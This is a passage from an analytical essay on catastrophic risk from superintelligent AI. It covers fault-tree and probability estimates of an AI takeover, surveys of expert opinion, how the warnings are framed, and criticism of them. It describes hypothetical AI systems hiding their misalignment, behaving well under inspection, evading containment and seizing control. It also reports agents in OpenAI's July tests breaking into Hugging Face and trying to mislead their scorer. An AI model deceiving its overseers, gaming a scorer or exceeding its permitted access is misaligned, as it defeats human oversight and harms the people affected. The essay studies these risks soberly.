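War depends least on what the technology can do, because a mistaken belief that a rival was about to build ASI could be enough to start one. Jedlička makes a similar point about conflict within societies, using "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life caused by people expecting superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires only many flawed or misused systems in important places, not ASI. Deliberate killing might require only one dangerous ability.

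A coup would need machines to do the physical work and AI that could replace many soldiers and officials, which is closer to AGI than to ASI. That might be enough to take over one country. To rule the world permanently, the plotters would have to overcome or deter every other state, which would probably take ASI.

Gradual disempowerment could begin with much weaker systems, but its final stages require machines that are cheaper and better than people at almost everything. Together, such machines might amount to a collective superintelligence.

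Weaker AI could therefore cause several of these disasters, but people would usually have a better chance of recovering from them. An ASI could take that chance away by giving a dictator or the winner of a war the means to defeat every later challenge. Nuclear war is the main exception, because it might end civilisation with weapons that already exist.

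## The conditions that must combine for a catastrophe, and estimates of its probability

Of these pathways, the one in which an ASI itself takes control has had the most formal analysis. It would require several things to go wrong together, and engineers have long had a method for analysing accidents of that kind.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes. The accident is at the top, and the events that could produce it branch out below, connected by two kinds of gate. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below the gate happens, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does.

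Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main pump stops and its backup pump fails. The main pump stops in one year out of a hundred. The backup has a 2% chance of having no power and a 3% chance of being blocked by a closed valve. Either fault disables it, so it fails with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 5%. Both pumps then fail about once in 2,000 years. This calculation assumes the events are independent, which would be false if an earthquake could both stop the main pump and cut the power.

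The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They explain that the method works well when engineers can list a machine's possible failures in advance. It works less well for AI, because general-purpose systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

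### Six conditions for a takeover disaster

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for one scenario. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and its successors become superintelligent. The resulting ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Takeoff to ASI is possible.
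2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

The first three conditions give an ASI the power to do harm, and the other three lead it to use that power. Barrett and Baum use "containment" to mean anything that stops an ASI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. For example, developers might limit its self-improvement or restrict what it can affect, or other AI systems might police it. Deterrence may add little protection, since Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI that was already able to dominate the world.

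People may meet the second condition without noticing. Barrett and Baum considered several kinds of seed AI, including a copy of a human brain and a system that is excellent at AI research but worse than people at most other things. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that self-improvement can happen across a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as well as in a single program that rewrites its own code. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

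The condition about human attempts to make the goals safe has its own large tree, which is partly unfinished. Barrett and Baum list four safety measures that developers might build in before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and any other measure. They did not know whether one would be enough or an AI would need all four, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is about 6% when one success is enough and 94% when all four must succeed.

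They also assume that losing control to an ASI is not in itself a catastrophe, though they call this contestable and do not endorse it. On that assumption, a benevolent machine government that nobody could remove would not count as a catastrophe. If permanent loss of control is regarded as irreparable harm, the first three conditions are enough for a catastrophe.

### Turning the conditions into a probability

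Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought many of the quantities too uncertain. The figures below are therefore only illustrations.

If the six conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26.

So the six conditions probably won't all hold, even though each is likely on its own. If loss of control already counts as a catastrophe, only three conditions are needed, and the same figures give 0.8³, or about 51%.

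The result depends on the structure of the tree as well as the numbers, and the published version seems to contain a mistake. Barrett and Baum divide containment into limits on takeoff and measures that hold an ASI once it exists. They write that containment fails if the first "or" the second fails, but then explain that an ASI gains its advantage if the AI takes off *and* nobody contains the result, which requires an AND gate. The explanation must be right, because limits that stopped anyone from creating an ASI would leave nothing to contain. If each part has an 80% chance of failing, containment has a 64% chance of failing with an AND gate and a 96% chance with an OR gate. With the other five conditions still at 80%, the overall probability is 21% with the AND gate and 31% with the OR gate.

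Assuming that the conditions are independent is a more serious problem. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each condition has a 98% chance of holding, and if it is easy, each has a 62% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all six hold is 89% in the hard case and 6% in the easy case, which averages 47%.

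Dependence between the conditions can also lower the overall probability. A frightening takeoff might persuade governments to spend far more on safety, so that the early conditions make the later ones less likely. Without information about how the conditions are linked, six conditions that are each 80% likely could have any combined probability from zero to 80%. Estimating how likely each condition is *given that the earlier ones hold* solves this problem, because these conditional probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the events are independent. However, people find them harder to judge. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams that represent such links, but note that experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for these too.

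The tree also omits other routes to irreparable harm, including coups, wars, gradual disempowerment and an ASI that human researchers build without a self-improvement loop. If these routes together had an independent 20% chance of causing such harm, the original 26% estimate would rise to 1 − (0.74 × 0.80), or about 41%.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did put numbers on his steps, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

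1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This will end in the permanent disempowerment of almost all of humanity (40%).
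6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes to the estimates can double the total. Raising the first five figures to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, an increase of at most eleven points each, gives 10%. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise about the politics and technology of 2070 deserves 40% or 46%. Recent progress bears mainly on the first two premises, and someone who now regards both as certain but keeps Carlsmith's other figures also gets about 10%.

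Carlsmith thinks his last premise, that it would be a catastrophe for humans to lose power permanently, is almost certainly true. Barrett and Baum assume nearly the opposite in their model. Carlsmith's estimate would therefore be much lower for a reader who was content to live under a benevolent machine.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book for something much closer to certainty. Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, reduce the book to a claim that building ASI with current techniques causes a catastrophe for civilisation. They offer "one interpretation" of the argument in four parts:

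- **Reachable.** Current techniques can produce superintelligence, because abilities grow with computing power and data and no barrier stops them short.
- **Unaligned.** Developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces. Such systems tend to seek power, and mere indifference to people would be enough to kill them.
- **Overpowers.** A misaligned ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage and evades containment.
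- **Irreversible.** The first lethal failure is final, and the machine conceals its misalignment until people have already lost control.

The table sets the three arguments side by side.

| Question | Barrett and Baum | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people build it? | Takeoff is possible | Feasible by 2070 | Reachable |
| Will they? | People create a seed AI | Strong incentives | Assumed ("if anyone builds it") |
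| Will its goals be dangerous? | Human attempts fail, and the AI does not correct itself | Alignment is much harder, and some systems seek power | Unaligned |
| Will it prevail? | Containment and deterrence fail | Humanity loses power | Overpowers |
| Is the result irreparable? | Not from loss of control alone | Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Irreversible |

The "if" in the book's title makes its claim conditional on someone having built an ASI with current techniques. Whether those techniques can produce one matters only for showing that the danger is real today. A person could therefore accept the conditional claim in full and still put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, because they expected current techniques to fall short or governments to stop the attempt.

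For all four claims to hold with a probability of 95%, each would need a probability of almost 99% on average, given the ones before it. The claim about finality could perhaps be that strong, since extinction is final by definition. It is harder to be so sure that a misaligned machine would win, or that it would give no usable warning.

Barrett and colleagues find several of the book's assumptions "true enough" to use, including that reinforcement learning should be expected to produce power-seeking. That last judgment seems generous, since METR knew of no serious case of it outside artificial scenarios. They are more doubtful that the past link between computing power and ability will hold until ASI. They suspect that nobody could fully dismiss every significant objection to the argument, and they note that its framing leaves out disasters that weaker systems might cause through human malice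 or the erosion of institutions.

### Whether multiplying probabilities misleads

Yudkowsky objects to estimates like Carlsmith's 5% because almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough steps. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Trump's win does not prove the 2% wrong, but the stages were clearly linked, since a candidate popular enough to survive the first five would probably survive the sixth.

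People who multiply these probabilities can go wrong even if they know about this problem. They tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, and each cautious "80%" lowers the product. Six conditions at 80% each give 26%, but if someone split them into twelve and gave each one 80%, the result would drop to 7% without any new evidence about AI. They may also overlook ways the event could happen without one of their steps.

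The opposite error is at least as well documented. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a suspension preceded by an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension with or without one. The invasion made the story easier to believe because it supplied a cause for the suspension.

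Warnings about ASI often come as stories, such as one in which a machine hides its goals, earns money, hires a laboratory and releases a virus. Each added detail makes the story seem more convincing but makes that exact sequence less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that the stories are only examples and that the machine would have many other ways to win. That reply is good if the other ways exist, but their existence has to be argued separately for each kind of route, as in a fault tree.

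Soares has also argued that survival, not catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In Barrett and Baum's tree, survival needs only one condition to fail, but the tree covers a single ASI. If three separate projects each had an independent 26% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one would is about 60%.

The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A reasonable precaution is to estimate the total both directly and step by step, then look for the cause of any gap. If a person's direct estimate of catastrophe is 50% but multiplying the steps gives 5%, they have either missed a route to catastrophe or believed a story too readily.

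### Recent surveys

There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement. Surveys therefore collect judgements, and their results depend heavily on who answers and on the definition of catastrophe.

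The newest results, from November 2026, provide little evidence about the probability itself. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a view about policy, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from an earlier survey of researchers. The models learned from text that includes people's published estimates, so their answers are closer to a repetition of existing views than to 241 additional expert opinions.

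The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more informative survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill over a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and another for a rapid scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

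| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid column addresses how dangerous ASI would be if people built it more directly than most surveys do. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI would be the main threat. But the threshold for a catastrophe, the loss of a tenth of the population, is a poor measure of irreparable harm. Humanity could recover from such a loss, and the threshold excludes a permanent loss of control in which no one dies.

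The median expert gave a 62% chance of a lesser disaster by the end of 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters disagreed about whether such events would lead to protective rules in time to prevent something far worse.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a late-2025 study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how others answered. The 272 participants judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current trends continue.

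This is less alarming than it sounds beside the forecasters' 1% by 2030, because "catastrophic" meant something much milder. A news release from the University of Queensland (2026) gives the threshold as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The same release says that pragmatic safety measures would leave five of the 24 risks above 10%, so the experts thought much of the danger could be avoided.

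Who is surveyed can affect the estimates even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard talk on the subject, asked before it began, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. They had chosen to attend, and their question differed slightly from the one researchers had answered. By contrast, after a University College London team surveyed over 4,000 researchers, Karanam answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

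### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The most quoted estimates come from autumn 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates.

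The survey also contained an example of Tversky and Kahneman's error. Another group of respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

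Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a different complaint, from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and only about one in seven did. Dietterich declined because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. If others declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high, though some worried researchers may also have been too busy to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

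*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes an earlier forecasting tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters discussed their disagreements. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

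Superforecasters have a worse record on AI than AI experts, which weakens the case for preferring their lower number on the strength of their better general record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in a working paper on the same expert panel that answered the 2026 survey that its median forecast was a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and OpenAI's agents solved one in 2026.

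The 2026 panel's answers link the speed of AI progress to its danger, although misjudging one is not the same as misjudging the other. The panel's median estimate for 2100 is five times higher after rapid progress than after slow progress, so anyone who thinks rapid progress has become more likely should move towards the higher figure. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about capabilities in Todd's comparison, but that doesn't make them equally good judges of whether people will stay in control.

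Individual estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy. Some laboratory employees have also published estimates, such as the Anthropic researcher in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Part of the spread comes from different definitions of catastrophe. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano's estimate of a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, by any means, within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists his estimate of a 20% chance that most humans die in the same period.

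People also disagree about the same question, and a median doesn't show how much they disagree or how uncertain each of them is. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts.

Advocates of a halt tend to summarise the risk in one figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) states that many experts see "around a 10% chance" that AI will cause human extinction. It also cites the 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Ten per cent is a reasonable round number between that survey's median and mean estimates for extinction or disempowerment. However, it is twice the median, and the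 question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose power.

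## How the warnings are framed and criticised

People warned about superintelligent machines for decades before anyone estimated the danger as a percentage. The wording of the warnings has changed considerably since then. The wording matters because many critics object to how the warnings are framed, or to who is giving them, without disputing the argument's premises.

### From Turing to the 2025 book

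Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, expected machines that learned from experience to outstrip people's "feeble powers" before long. He thought people should then expect the machines to take control, an idea he took from Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. He wrote this lightly and proposed nothing to prevent it. In a BBC talk the same year, he treated the harm mostly as an injury to human pride, saying that even if people could keep the machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

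In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described how a machine could do damage without being more intelligent than its owner. He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried most about speed, because a machine might finish its task long before anyone understood what it was doing. If an owner programmed a bottle factory for maximum output, unsold bottles might bankrupt the business before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country to win on points. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want.

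Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. At a NASA symposium in 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his own idea, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The thirty years ended in 2023, though Vinge had also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030.

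Bostrom turned the warning into a field of study. He introduced the term "existential risk" and the example of the paperclip maker in his papers, and in his 2014 book he compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, credits the book with organising incoherent fears into a rigorous framework. But in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, he also argues that Bostrom's careful classification of routes to superintelligence and ways it could fail made wild speculation look scientific.

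In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, reduced the warning to one sentence, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The sentence gives no probability, mechanism or date, and does not call for a halt to any development. These omissions helped people who disagreed about all those points to sign it, including the heads of the leading AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four of Anthropic's leaders among the signatories. Nobody from the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition, though 15 of their staff had done so by November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of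 the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

At the other extreme, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents extinction as the certain result of building superintelligence. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could sign the 2023 sentence but would have to call the title false.

### The recurring frames

Good's remark about the last invention people need to make has lasted partly because it attributes both the hope and the danger to the same machine. It also makes invention sound like all that matters, although someone still has to build and use what the machine invents, and someone will presumably own the machine.

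Turing, Vinge and Russell all compared machines with a more capable species. The comparison is the best way to explain how, even without being hated, people could lose control to machines as chimpanzees did to humans. But people can design machines, choose their training and test them before use, which chimpanzees could not do with humans. The comparison also sets all people against all machines, so it leaves out the danger of a dictator with an obedient ASI.

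Wiener's bottle factory example presents the danger as an engineering accident, as do Yudkowsky and Soares's references to the loss of the Viking lander and the *Titan* submersible. This framing directs attention to the makers, who chose the objective and could have tested it better. It can also be too reassuring, because an ASI might behave well during an inspection and wait for a better opportunity, which a faulty valve does not do.

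Pandemics and nuclear war are useful comparisons for governments, which already spend money and negotiate treaties to prevent disasters that may never happen. But the comparisons explain almost nothing about how AI would cause a disaster. Researchers can study past epidemics and nuclear tests, but nobody has ever observed an ASI. The comparisons also obscure the political difficulty that companies and their investors expect to earn enormous sums from advanced AI and many of its users like it, whereas hardly anyone profits from spreading a plague.

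Popular discussion pictures the danger through the 1984 film *The Terminator*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from the film, according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance*. The film makes the danger familiar but also easy to dismiss. Its murderous robots also obscure one of the argument's main points, that a machine could do terrible harm without malice.

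The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research rejects the idea of a separate machine mind. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years and asked his listeners to think of it as a collective system that regulates itself. His view is a useful reminder that AI works inside human institutions. But the worry about ASI is that, unlike every earlier collective, it might not need people to run it.

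### The warnings of September 2026

The bluntest wording has come from inside the companies. On 8 September 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to be first because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

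Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his personal estimate that the chance of this is more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Gaydio's report includes his qualification that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about AI using its abilities to build smarter versions of itself.

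Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

These posts contained little new argument. They were testimony that people who see unreleased models are frightened, which is worth taking seriously but hard to check. Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and it is at least double the median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers, even though it covers only deaths in the next ten years.

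Insiders had issued warnings before Coxon. The Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned in February, warning that the "world is in peril", as Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports. Fortune (2026) suggested that Coxon's might be the first such warning to reach the mainstream. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

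Axios also notes that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology nobody has built. It compares the way most people hear the figure to hearing Boeing's head of safety announce, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public's reading seems more sensible, because being very uncertain whether a machine will kill everyone is not a reason to worry less about it.

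Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses softer words than his staff. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean many things short of extinction. In September 2026 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), complains that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". The two interviews could easily leave a listener with opposite ideas of what he thinks.

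### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic, whose leaders had signed the Center's one-sentence statement in 2023, of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, links the charge about pledges to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development.

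More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories hold very different views on AI. Soares and Yampolskiy expect superintelligence to be lethal, while Pinker doubts that intelligent machines would want to dominate anyone. Dietterich had declined to answer the 2023 survey because he thought it one-sided, and Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

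The statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so people can sign it without believing the warning. They need only think that a company should not do something it calls so dangerous, or that it should not have so much power. The list of names is therefore good evidence of distrust in Anthropic, but not of how likely extinction is.

A company spokesperson answered that Anthropic wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. The company's defence depends on what its rivals do, because a careful leader could make the race more dangerous if rivals copy its products faster than its precautions.

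### Criticism of the argument

The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the premise that people can build ASI. He responded to Coxon and Hubinger the next day in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and set out his reasons in a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). He writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. He thinks many key innovations would have to come first, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough on its own. He calls recursive self-improvement an old trope that lets people discuss frightening scenarios without engaging with technical details.

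Newport is right that nobody has a design for an ASI, but nobody had a design for the abilities of today's models either. Self-improvement is no longer only a trope, and the estimates of how fast it could go are poor and do not support his confidence that ASI is far away. He published the second essay in the same week that OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Even if ASI is far away, the conditional claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title could still be true.

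His other argument is stronger. He argues that people who think they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's July tests, which ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such behaviour, which is a reason to stop it whether or not one believes in superintelligence.

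In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, criticises several premises behind the warnings. Like Kelly, he denies that intelligence is a measurable quantity. He also argues that self-improvement always runs into limits. For example, a programmer might cut a browser's page-loading time from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but the page can never arrive before the user asks for it. This is true, but it doesn't show where the limit for intelligence lies, and the danger requires only that the limit be well above human ability.

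Kaplan's main objection is that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. He writes that a superintelligent machine would wait for input, and that a machine that did anything else would have a bug. He cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence, because the AI finished its task and "dutifully reported its results" instead of pursuing a life of its own. He was writing the day after the news broke, before investigators reported that many agents had tried to mislead the scorer and that some knew the attack was unethical. Kaplan could still call all of this a bug, but that would not reduce the problem, because a bug in a machine more powerful than its owners is exactly what Wiener was worried about.

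### Criticism of motives

Other critics focus more on who gains from describing the danger than on whether it is real. O'Sullivan argues that the executives who warn of superintelligence while building it have made themselves look like humanity's reluctant guardians. In his account, their warnings imply that if the technology is both inevitable and deadly, the responsible thing is to give the most careful company money, computing power and freedom from interference. Each company can then justify its speed by pointing to a less careful rival. He doubts that the executives are sincere, and cites November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days.

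VandeHei and Allen report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before an expected share offering, and many people saw it as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

The evidence for this is mixed. Coxon gave up his job, insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and said that executives tone down their fears when talking to the press. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But American companies must disclose serious risks before selling shares to the public, so the passage doesn't show whether the warning was sincere or a sales tactic. The offering raised more than $81 billion, which suggests that the warning did not frighten investors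 away.

If the companies were issuing these warnings to help sell their products, their leaders' estimates would deserve little weight, because accepting an estimate requires trust in the person giving it. The argument itself would be no weaker, since anyone can examine its premises without trusting an executive. Wiener presented much of the same argument in 1960, when he had no AI company to promote. O'Sullivan mostly accepts this distinction between the estimates and the argument. He writes that his proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives, and that his concern is who gets to decide.

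O'Sullivan's criticism counts heavily against one argument the companies often add, that somebody will build ASI anyway, so it had better be them. He calls this inevitability "manufactured" through choices about funding and attention. People who are convinced of the danger have even more reason than he does to reject that argument.

### Whether the warnings crowd out present harms

Long before Coxon resigned, critics said that talk of superintelligence misdirects governments. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is an early example. O'Sullivan lists harms he thinks the public is ignoring: algorithms that direct warehouse workers' every movement, trauma among content moderators from the material they review, biased policing software, and pollution from data centres. As evidence of misplaced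 priorities, he points to Britain's taskforce on frontier AI and an American executive order that put its strictest duties on the developers of very large models. But President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before his essay appeared, so it is a weak example of a government fixated on the distant future.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract the public from harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group remained more concerned about the immediate harms than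 about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It doesn't settle O'Sullivan's complaint, which is mainly about legislators, researchers and donors. Parliaments have limited time, and a doctoral student who works on aligning future systems is not auditing present ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much effort is diverted this way. But some remedies would address both present and future harms. O'Sullivan suggests requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research.

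### Why people disagree

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect to happen. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds ASI first will control it and overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, nobody will control it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing order. The first two camps disagree about whether owners can keep control of ASI, and both disagree with the third about how far and how fast the technology will go. The replacement category is so broad that it includes both optimists and pessimists. One of the four researchers, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

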